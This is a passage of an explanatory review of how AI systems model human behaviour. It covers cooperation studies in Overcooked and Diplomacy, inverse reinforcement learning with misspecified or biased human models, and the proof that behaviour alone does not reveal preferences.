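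The guarantee also fails with three or more players, even if they compete for a fixed prize. With two players, an opponent's bad move can only help the agent, but in a larger group it may help a third player instead. This happens in the guessing game, where a guess of 0 cannot lose against one opponent but loses in a group of 18 whose other members guess too high. Self-play can still produce strong agents for games with many players, as it has in six-player poker, but the two-player theorem doesn't explain why.

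### Sharing a kitchen in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns 20 points. They have to divide up the work and keep out of each other's way.

The researchers recorded pairs of people in five kitchens, with about 16 recordings for each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a separate program on each half to imitate human players. One program served as a training partner for an agent. The other stood in for a person during tests, so that the agent was tested with a partner it had not trained with.

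Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the stand-in. Agents trained in a varied population of other agents had the same trouble. The agent that had practised with the first imitator did considerably better than either.

A clumsy partner limits any team's score, so part of the drop was unavoidable. To find out how much, the researchers trained another agent directly with the stand-in they used for testing. The self-play agents scored well below that agent too, which means they were handling their partner badly.

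Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Teams that included the agent trained with an imitator scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant, though smaller than in the simulations. In some cases these teams also outscored pairs of people.

The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one, and stood waiting for its soup while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would go the same way round, and kept colliding with people who went the other way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap was narrower with real people because people figured out the agents' habits and worked around them, which the imitator couldn't do.

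Alternatively, an erratic training partner may help only because it prepares an agent for more situations, whether or not the partner resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely, since training with a varied population should then have had the same benefit, but it didn't. They accept that training across a much wider set of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

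Having a human model is not always better than having none. The researchers also tried a planner that calculated its moves from an exact prediction of its partner's behaviour. It did well when the prediction was correct, but it got stuck in loops when they gave it one imitator's behaviour as the prediction and paired it with the other. A small error was enough to cause this because the planner relied completely on the prediction.

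### Diplomacy among copies and among people

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one can win outright, but players need one another's help to advance. A unit usually needs another unit's support to take a defended province, and the support order must exactly match the attack order. All players reveal their orders at the same time. Researchers often use the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and must rely on shared expectations.

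An early Diplomacy agent, DipNet, learned by imitating moves from about 150,000 human games. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) reports that further reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent towards moves that earn more reward, did not improve it. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, using no human games. DORA took 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy.

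In the seven-player game, however, DORA and SearchBot, an agent built on human games, each did badly when playing alone against six copies of the other. An equal share of the points would have been 14.3%. DORA got 11.0% against six SearchBots, and SearchBot got 1.1% against six DORAs.

DORA also did badly among DORAs from a different training run. When the researchers repeated the training from another random starting point and placed one agent from each run among six from the other, the lone agents scored 7.5% and 3.2%. No player in these games was human or had learned from humans, so human error cannot explain the low scores. Agents from the two runs had most likely learned different conventions about whom to help and how.

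Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, compare this to language. Agents that invented a way of communicating among themselves would almost certainly not arrive at English, however long they trained. Their repair keeps self-play but makes the agent pay for straying from human play. It maximises:

expected score − λ × distance from human play

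They measure the distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as one set of probabilities departs from another, and they take the human probabilities from a program that imitates recorded games. λ sets the price of straying. If the other players' behaviour is held fixed, the best strategy is:

P(a) ∝ H(a) × exp(U(a)/λ)

H(a) is the probability that a human player would choose action a, and U(a) is the action's expected score. This is the noisily rational model with β = 1/λ, except that each action's weight also depends on how often people choose it. Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, although A's expected score is 0.5 and B's is 0.6. With λ = 10, the strategy's probability of choosing A is 90%, the same as people's. It falls to 77% with λ = 0.1 and to almost zero with λ = 0.01.

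During planning, the new agent, Diplodocus, treats the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, some playing close to human habit and some closer to the best available play. It then chooses its own moves with a low λ, so it can expect a person to make a conventional but weak move without making the same move itself.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA and two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people did not know which player was the agent. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26%. DORA scored 13%, slightly less than an equal share, and ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games.

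A simpler agent, trained to give the best reply to the imitation program, scored 23%. Each agent played only 50 games, so the margins of error are too wide to show whether Diplodocus was better. The tournament is good evidence that a model of human play helps, but weaker evidence for Diplodocus's way of using one. Diplodocus had a clearer lead in a larger set of games against other programs, where it scored 28% to 29% and the simpler agent scored 18%.

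### More varied partners, and people who adapt

Later work on *Overcooked* has tried to give agents a wider range of partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared imitation programs with the recorded people they were meant to copy, measuring what share of the onions and finished soups each partner handled. The programs did not cover the full range of human behaviour, so an agent can score well with them and still be unable to work with some people.

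*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a program that learns from simulated cooks and a small amount of human data to generate many different partners. The researchers can steer it towards partners who behave more like people. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) combines generated partners with adversarial training, which concentrates on cases that the agent handles badly. Adversarial training needs some care in a cooperative game, because the most difficult partner is one who sabotages the cooking, and practice with saboteurs teaches an agent little about ordinary people.

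The 2025 researchers tested their method with 40 people, each of whom played six rounds with different agents. They used only the two most complex kitchens, including one where a team can make two dishes from different ingredients. In that kitchen, the agent has to work out which dish its partner is making before it can help.

Even a perfect record of how people play with one another may not predict how they will play with a machine. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment with the guessing game, played for a £3 prize. People guessed lower against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose 0. Tests that use recorded human opponents, such as *BehaviorBench*, cannot detect this kind of change, because a recording stays the same whoever plays against it. Carroll and colleagues suggest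 collecting new data as people play with the latest version of an agent, and retraining the human model on it. The retraining would have to continue for as long as people kept adapting to the agent.

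## Inferring what people want from behaviour that contains mistakes

The agents that played *Overcooked* and *Diplomacy* could take their human partners' goals from the rules, which define what earns points. A household robot has to infer people's goals from their behaviour. If it sees someone skip breakfast or leave a drill on the stairs, it has to work out whether the person meant to. If its model of human behaviour is wrong, it will learn the wrong goals and may pursue them competently.

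### From actions to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that explains recorded behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. For each candidate reward function, the program uses a model of human behaviour to calculate how a person who wanted what that function rewards would act in each situation, and so how probable the recorded actions would be. After testing many candidates, it either keeps the one that makes the recorded actions most probable or uses Bayes' rule to give each candidate a probability.

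Most tasks take many steps, so the model of human behaviour has to cover planning as well as single choices. The usual version assumes that people know how the world works, look ahead to the end of the task, and choose each action with random errors, as in the noisily rational model.

A robot could copy what people do instead of inferring what they want. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed inferring rewards in 2000 to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward to pursue. They also argued that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a list of what to do in every situation. A car that has worked out a tired driver's destination can find a better route instead of copying his wrong turns.

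That advantage depends on the human model. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is well known that the standard models are misspecified in most applications. A small example shows how much damage misspecification can do.

### Four late nights out of five

A man would rather be in bed by eleven than watch another episode of a series, and he says so every morning. The early night is worth 2 units more to him than the episode. But at eleven the next episode is one click away, and he watches it four nights out of five. His home assistant observes five nights and must decide whether to start the next episode automatically.

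Suppose the assistant uses the noisily rational model with β = 1. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that he prefers the early night to the episode by 2 units and that he prefers the episode by the same amount. Under either hypothesis, he is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to choose the option he prefers as the other one. Each late night therefore multiplies the odds that he prefers the episode by 7.4, and each early night divides them by 7.4. After four late nights and one early one, the odds are e⁶ (about 403) to 1 in favour of the wrong preference.

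Five more nights at the same rate raise the odds to about 163,000 to 1. Because his lapses are systematic, each week of evidence makes the assistant more confident in its wrong conclusion.

Now suppose the model adds 3 units of temptation to the episode. Temptation affects what he does at eleven o'clock but doesn't count as part of what he wants. If he prefers the early night by 2 units, the episode comes out 1 unit ahead, and he watches it on 73% of nights. If he prefers the episode by 2 units, it comes out 5 units ahead, and he watches it on 99.3% of nights.

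The single early night is now the most informative of the five. It is 40 times as likely if he prefers to sleep as if he prefers the episode. Each late night is only 1.36 times as likely if he prefers the episode, so the four together are about 3.4 times as likely. Dividing 40 by 3.4 gives odds of about 12 to 1 that he prefers the early night, which he does. After ten nights at the same rate, the odds are about 139 to 1.

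The five nights alone are not enough to work out the 3 units of temptation. Another man might feel no temptation and prefer the episode to sleep by about 1.4 units. He would also watch it four nights out of five, and the model that includes temptation would wrongly imply that he would rather be asleep. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. The assistant needs other evidence, such as his complaints in the morning or a timer he sets in the afternoon to switch the television off.

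A program that assumes people choose perfectly can also keep that assumption by attributing more specific goals to them. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of someone who eats a lot of cake but always wears a seat belt. The program could conclude that this person wants to avoid dying in a crash but doesn't mind dying from the effects of eating cake.

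Horter and colleagues propose a more cautious repair for tuning language models, which is to lower β for comparisons where a cognitive bias has probably distorted the rater's judgement. In the television example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the odds for the wrong preference from 403 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1. But the choices still count as evidence for the wrong preference, so after 50 nights at the same rate the odds are back at 403 to 1. Lowering β works better when the program also has many unbiased choices to learn from, because it gives the biased ones less weight.

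### Allowing for procrastination

The assistant might do better if it allowed for temptation and estimated its strength. In a 2017 essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans try this on a simulated procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The task takes 1 unit of effort whichever day she does it, and finishing later is slightly worse. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last day.

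One program models Alice as rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to the finished paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally does the work, the program can explain the whole sequence only as a great deal of noise, so its estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, despite nine days of observation.

The other program allows for hyperbolic discounting, which means giving too much weight to whatever is immediate. Someone with this bias may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. Steinhardt and Evans did not specify whether Alice had the bias or how strong it was. The program estimated both along with her wants, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

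### Simulated people with known biases

Such methods are hard to test on real people because nobody has an independent record of what they want. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people whose wants and biases they had chosen. A rational agent values an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of what is likely to follow. The researchers changed one part of this calculation at a time. Some simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, some overestimated their luck or their control over events, and some gave losses extra weight.

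The researchers placed these people in 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions, and in a grid of icy squares with holes to avoid. A program used each person's behaviour to calculate the probability of every possible reward function. The researchers scored the program by the probability it gave to the person's true reward function.

When the program wrongly assumed noisy rationality, it often scored worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. The television example shows how this can happen. The assistant initially put the probability that the man preferred to sleep at 50%, and after five nights it had lowered that to about 0.25%.

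In the icy grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The noisily rational model assumes that they considered both, so it infers that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one.

In many cases, a program that modelled the right type of bias, but at the wrong strength, still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Some simulated people were short-sighted because they ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and others because they gave steadily less weight to later rewards. A program that modelled one kind of short-sightedness as the other also did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

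Surprisingly, when the program had exactly the right model of the simulated people, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which their choices revealed more about what they wanted than perfectly rational choices did. A perfectly rational tea drinker orders tea every day, whether she prefers it to coffee slightly or strongly. If she is noisily rational and the program knows β, it can infer the strength of her preference from how often she orders coffee.

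Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars however much they cared about speed. The program typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned three steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but if they cared a lot, they left the road to overtake. For these drivers, the program typically gave the true reward function a probability of 50%.

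Chan and colleagues suggest that people might be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to a robot, which seems unwise for driving. The gain also requires a precise model of the bias, which is much harder to obtain than the rough model that beat the default.

### When a small error stays small

Models of human behaviour will always contain some error, so engineers need to know whether a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong answer or a disastrous one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that either can happen.

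Their negative result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel to any angle. For any recorded set of actions and any assumed human model, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true wants are very different from the ones the program infers. They do this by changing the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the record. If the record contains a turn of 12.3 degrees, the constructed person is unusually likely to choose 12.3 degrees and otherwise fits the model. The change affects such a narrow range of actions that the person's overall behaviour barely differs from the model's predictions, but the program bases its answer on exactly those actions.

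Real people are unlikely to be biased at precisely the points where someone happened to record them. To exclude such cases, Hong and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that a single reward function fits the person's behaviour best. The second is a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla attractive again. On these assumptions they prove that:

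average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the model's forecast. The constant c is larger when the data distinguish more sharply between rewards. Under these conditions, every improvement to the human model lowers the limit on the error in the inferred reward. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared reward error, so the limit on the reward error itself falls by about 29%.

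The guarantee depends heavily on these assumptions. The first removes the ambiguity that made the 3 units of temptation necessary, and Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task in which the second fails. The formula is also hard to use in practice, because it measures the model's error at the person's true reward, which the engineer doesn't know. If the noisily rational assistant may choose any strength of preference, it can match the man's four late nights in five perfectly by giving the episode an advantage of 1.4 units. At his true preference, the same model forecasts late nights only 12% of the time. A close fit to the data is therefore no evidence that the guarantee is tight.

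The experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, simulated people chose between a distant goal and a nearer reward, with lava to avoid and a 30% chance that any move would go astray. Some underestimated that chance, so they headed for the goal when the nearer reward was the better choice. A program that assumes they understood the risk will overestimate how much they value the goal. Others were short-sighted. With both kinds of mistake, a small error in the program's model of the person led to a small error in the inferred reward.

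Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which misleads a program that models them as skilled pilots. The researchers trained an imitation program on the recordings and mixed its behaviour into the model of a skilled pilot. The program located the pad more accurately as the proportion of imitated behaviour increased.

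The imitation program also simulated the people whose goals the model had to infer, so the most human version of the model was exactly right by construction. In this setup, the error shrank smoothly as the model improved, but that doesn't show how to get a better model when nobody knows people's goals.

People also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes assume that the way a person chooses stays fixed. Someone may have the same goal in her first ten landings as in her hundredth but make very different mistakes, and a program that combines data from all of them needs to allow for that change.

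### Learning the biases from data

Psychologists have described many biases, and some probably remain undiscovered. A program that could learn biases from examples would not need a list of them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this idea on simulated people in mazes in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Each maze had 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty.

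There were twelve kinds of simulated people. One was perfectly rational, and five had a bias such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or a tendency to give in to nearby temptations. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network learned how each kind of person acted on what they wanted, and then used this to infer what people wanted from their actions.

The researchers tried two ways of training the network. In one, they gave it 7,000 demonstrations with the true rewards, so that it could learn the person's biases before inferring the rewards behind another 1,000. In the other, they gave it no true rewards but first trained it to plan like a rational agent, which amounts to assuming that people are close to rational. When they did neither, the inferred rewards were almost worthless.

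The researchers tested each inferred reward function by having a perfect planner maximise it and measuring how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The table gives some of the results. The same kind of neural network does the planning in the first three columns of figures, and an exact calculation for a rational person replaces it in the last.

| Simulated person | Network assumes rationality | Network assumes noisy rationality | Network learns biases, given some true rewards | Exact calculation assumes rationality |
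|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 97.5 |
| Short-sighted and noisy | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 83.4 |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning the biases raised the average by about 10 points over assuming noisy rationality. But the neural network only planned approximately, and using it instead of the exact calculation lowered the result for the rational person by about 11 points. For all five biased people without noise, the exact calculation also did better than the network that learned biases, even though it assumed they had no bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning biases.

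The table supports a milder conclusion. The exact calculation failed badly for several of the noisy people, and its average is well below that of the learned biases. An exact calculation that assumed noisy rationality would be a fairer comparison, but Shah and colleagues give no result for one. The mazes also made it easy to score well with the wrong model, because a biased person who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and knowing that is usually enough. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the neural planners of 2019 than about whether a program can learn people's biases.

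Rohin Shah later became less enthusiastic about the approach. He told Filan that he mostly agreed with defending the noisily rational model on the ground that it assumes so little, and he doubted that his paper would matter for making advanced AI safe. In his view, a helpful assistant should ask people what they want, read about the task and check its plans with them, and would get only a small part of its evidence from watching their behaviour. Asking could also help in the television example, since the man says every morning that he wishes he had gone to bed.

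### What the person knew and planned

Some behaviour seems to show a strange preference only because the observer has misjudged what the person knew. As Steinhardt and Evans point out, a program that assumes people have full knowledge will infer that someone who walks to a closed café wanted the walk. Someone who keeps forgetting his password and resetting it may seem to enjoy resetting passwords. A patient who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong bottle, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different goal.

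Long-term plans cause another difficulty. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A program that infers a love of boring work will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A program that correctly infers her goal can be right on only one more day, and small errors about how the work leads to the goal could cancel that advantage. Training a program to predict actions therefore does little to steer it towards the right explanation.

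The available data make this worse. Websites record short visits by many people more often than they follow one person for years. A company may know that a student read course notes every night, but not that she passed the exam and got the job she was studying for.

People can also want something sensible and plan for it badly. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studied this with a maze that has three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key can be used only once. In one example, a player who wants the red gem unlocks the first door without first collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second.

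Eighteen people watched the player's moves and judged which gem the player wanted. They recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the player would never reach it. At that point, the noisily rational model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, which the player could still reach without a key. The model assumes that players foresee the consequences of every move, and such a player would not have wasted the key if they wanted the red gem.

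The alternative model plans a few steps ahead, acts, and then plans again. It also allows for slips, such as a step in the wrong direction. Across 16 sequences of moves, its inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the average human judgement. When the sequences contained only slips, the noisily rational model did slightly better, as expected, because it is designed for random errors.

In a second experiment, players stacked lettered blocks to spell words, and the model also allowed for players confusing the goal itself. One player who meant to spell "pear" first built "paer". The 27 observers and the model still inferred the intended word. Alanqary and colleagues measured the model's agreement with human observers, who can also misjudge people, but in these examples the observers correctly identified the goals, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

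### Overlooked ice and limited foresight

Newer work models particular limits on human thinking. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice. On each icy patch, the car has a 40% chance of sliding to one side. The driver crosses two patches about equally often, because both routes would be reasonable if there were no ice.

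The researchers let standard inverse reinforcement learning explain the simulated driver's behaviour by adding a bonus for driving on ice and adjusting the driver's randomness and patience. The best-fitting model still drove more erratically than the simulated driver, sometimes failed to reach the destination, and largely avoided the second patch. An engineer could infer from this poor fit that the human model is wrong. The assistant in the television example has no such evidence, because the wrong preference fits the behaviour perfectly.

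Banerjee and colleagues instead estimated what the driver tends to overlook. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, the method accurately estimated tendencies to ignore ice and traffic cones, but it was less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually pay attention to them, so their behaviour gives little evidence of the inclination. The method also worked for 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. But it assumes that what the driver wants is already known, and it has not been tested on real people.

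Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did use real people in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. In one simulation, 52 participants crossed a road with traffic, and in another, 47 participants overtook cars on a highway. The researchers modelled each participant with a single reward function but several possible planning depths, from 2 to 10 steps for the pedestrians and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for the drivers. Another part of the model estimated how far ahead the participant was looking in each situation.

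They tested the model on traffic situations kept out of training. It correctly predicted 64.7% of actions for crossing and 71.8% for overtaking, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. A program that imitated the participants without inferring what they wanted did better than both, with 68.9% for crossing and 79.4% for overtaking.

The rewards inferred by the two methods were nevertheless similar, with average correlations of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. When Kim and colleagues trained a single method repeatedly, its results agreed only slightly more closely. Allowing for limited foresight clearly improved the predictions but changed the inferred rewards much less. The agreement also cannot show that either set of rewards is correct, because both may contain the same mistake.

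## The proof that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

The man who watched another episode four nights out of five might have been giving in to temptation or doing what he liked best. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that no record of behaviour, however long, can settle such a question unless the observer also assumes something about how people turn wants into actions. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018.

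### Three explanations for a cup of tea

The proof splits a person into two parts. The reward function represents what she wants. The planner turns those wants into actions, so it contains all her reasoning, habits and biases. Together they produce her policy, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation:

planner(reward function) = policy

A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if together they produce it. The observer has to work out from the policy which compatible pair is really hers. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy, so it can predict everything she will do and would learn nothing more by watching her.

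Suppose a woman always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the drink with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks the drink with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

Suppose three women always choose tea over coffee. The first prefers tea and chooses rationally, the second prefers coffee but always picks the option she likes less, and the third has a fixed habit and no preference. Each explanation pairs a set of preferences with a way of choosing, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct the same three pairs for any policy. In the first pair, whatever the person does earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so even locking herself out of her house counts as something she wanted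 to do.

People sometimes do the same thing for opposite reasons, so the second pair is less absurd than it looks. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice has a strong poker hand and Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet, which ends the hand. Two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand could explain her call. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win.

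### The no-free-lunch theorem

A no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learning method cannot succeed in general without assumptions about what it is learning. Armstrong and Mindermann's version states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy.

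In the tea example, suppose the woman may prefer tea, prefer coffee or not care, and a planner is any rule that assigns a drink to each of these three cases. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and three reward functions, which make 24 pairs. When she takes tea, 12 pairs are ruled out, but each reward function keeps four of its eight planners. If all 24 pairs were equally likely beforehand, the chance that she prefers tea is therefore still one in three after she chooses.

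Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding 5 to the reward for both drinks is harmless because it changes neither her choice nor which drink she prefers. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a wider family of reward functions that produce identical behaviour even when the observer knows the planner. For example, a bonus for entering the kitchen doesn't affect behaviour if the person loses it on leaving. Observing people in a wider range of environments can resolve some of these cases, but it may not help at all when the planner is unknown.

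An assistant that acts on such a guess can have high regret, which is the difference between the most reward it could have earned for the person and the reward it earned. If rewards run from −1 to 1, serving coffee to someone who values tea at 1 and coffee at −1 gives a regret of 2, the maximum. Always serving tea gives the same regret with someone who has the opposite tastes, while tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 with either person. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function will give it at least half the maximum regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply that theorem to people whose planners are unknown.

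*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short argument that more data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose two worlds would produce the same records, but the person wants tea in one and coffee in the other. A program given only the records must answer "tea" with the same probability in both worlds. If it is right 90% of the time in the first, it can be right at most 10% of the time in the second. In at least one of the two worlds, it will be wrong half the time or more.

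### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

No-free-lunch theorems seldom cause problems in practice, because a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, usually gets round them. For example, countless rules continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 57, but 10 is a better guess because it follows from a simpler rule. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this preference does not rule out the woman who gets every choice backwards.

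The paper measures a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Adding the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward function" to a program for the true pair makes it output the policy. A program for the policy can in turn be made to output any of the three pairs in the table with a short addition. For the fixed habit, the addition sets every reward to zero and has the planner output the policy regardless of the rewards. The true pair therefore cannot be much simpler than these three, which the paper calls degenerate.

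An observer who favours the simplest explanation of behaviour also cannot reliably tell a person's wants from their exact opposite. If the observer reverses the sign of every reward and makes the planner treat high rewards as low ones, the policy stays the same and the explanation grows by about two minus signs.

Even a small difference in length could matter, because a common way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program. If the minus signs added ten bits, the pair without them would be 1,024 times as likely. But a program that finds the lowest number doesn't have to be longer than one that finds the highest, so the true pair may not be the shorter one.

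The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair requires an extremely long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the conversions between pairs add only a small amount to a program's length, though how small is a matter of intuition.

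These steps show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible. To show that Occam's razor would favour one of them over the true pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true pair to be considerably more complex, which they argue for but don't prove. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A policy has to specify what each person pays. The true pair also has to specify how much of that price is a mistake, and do the same for every other bias.

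The true pair might still be the simplest, because if brains contain something like a planner and a set of wants, the shortest program for human behaviour may work by simulating them. Even then, the degenerate pairs and the reversed pair would be only slightly longer.

NeurIPS (2018) published three reviews of the submitted version. One reviewer praised the paper without serious reservations. Another objected that it involved no human subjects and that existing methods perform well enough despite the ambiguity. Those methods do perform well enough on many narrow tasks, but they already assume a particular planner, usually a noisily rational one.

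The third reviewer thought the no-free-lunch theorem added little to Everitt's and valued the argument about simplicity more. But the reviewer complained that the paper hadn't justified its assumption about the true pair's complexity, and that the supposedly small additions to a program's length could be large. The authors' reply about complexity persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score.

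The proof covers one measure of simplicity. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, notes that it doesn't clearly extend to the many other ways machine-learning engineers favour simple models, though he thinks those would probably fail too. The paper's appendix extends the result to measures that also count a program's running time, but two of the three degenerate pairs require an extra assumption about how the planner reads the reward function.

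### Prediction survives, but help does not

Compatible pairs all produce the same policy, so they all predict the same actions. The theorem therefore limits what an observer can learn about people's wants, but not how well it can predict their actions. A café deciding how much tea to buy doesn't need to know which of the three women it is serving. The Uber test car needed to predict that a pedestrian would cross the road, and could have done so without knowing whether she was acting in her own interests.

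*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist would lose nothing by using the angel theory, since it makes the same predictions. But the choice between explanations of behaviour matters, because an AI system may act on the one it picks. One commenter gives the example of a man who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. Two assistants could predict his behaviour equally well but disagree about which of his choices is a mistake. One might decide it is drinking coffee and help him cut down. The other might decide it is avoiding heroin, on the grounds that he would seek more if he tried it.

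Real observers never know an agent's whole policy, so their predictions are limited too. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study agents that choose the best action according to their own beliefs about cause and effect. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and an observer has complete data on how well each works in ordinary patients. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one set of beliefs, the first treatment has a 20% chance of success in these patients and the second an 80% chance. Under another, the chances are 80% and 40%. Both sets fit the data equally well, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose.

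More data from the new situation would resolve that uncertainty, but it would not help in the tea example, because the observer there already knows what the woman would do in every situation.

To help her, an assistant has to choose one of the explanations. It should serve tea if she likes tea, but coffee if she prefers coffee and gets her choices backwards. It could avoid choosing by always serving what she would have taken herself, but then it could never correct her mistakes.

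In a more realistic example, a shopper buys something after seeing a manipulative advertisement. A program that assumes she is rational will infer that she wanted it and show her more such advertisements. But the purchase is also compatible with another explanation, that her wants stayed the same and the advertisement led her to act against them.

### Why goals stay hard to infer with unlimited data

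In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, first posted in 2015, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, even though it leaves out every practical difficulty.

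He argues that an assistant needs a model of the mistakes made by the person it helps. A program that predicts a chess player's every move can play exactly as well as the player does. To play better on the player's behalf, it has to identify which of those moves to discard. Better predictions would only make it copy the player's blunders more closely.

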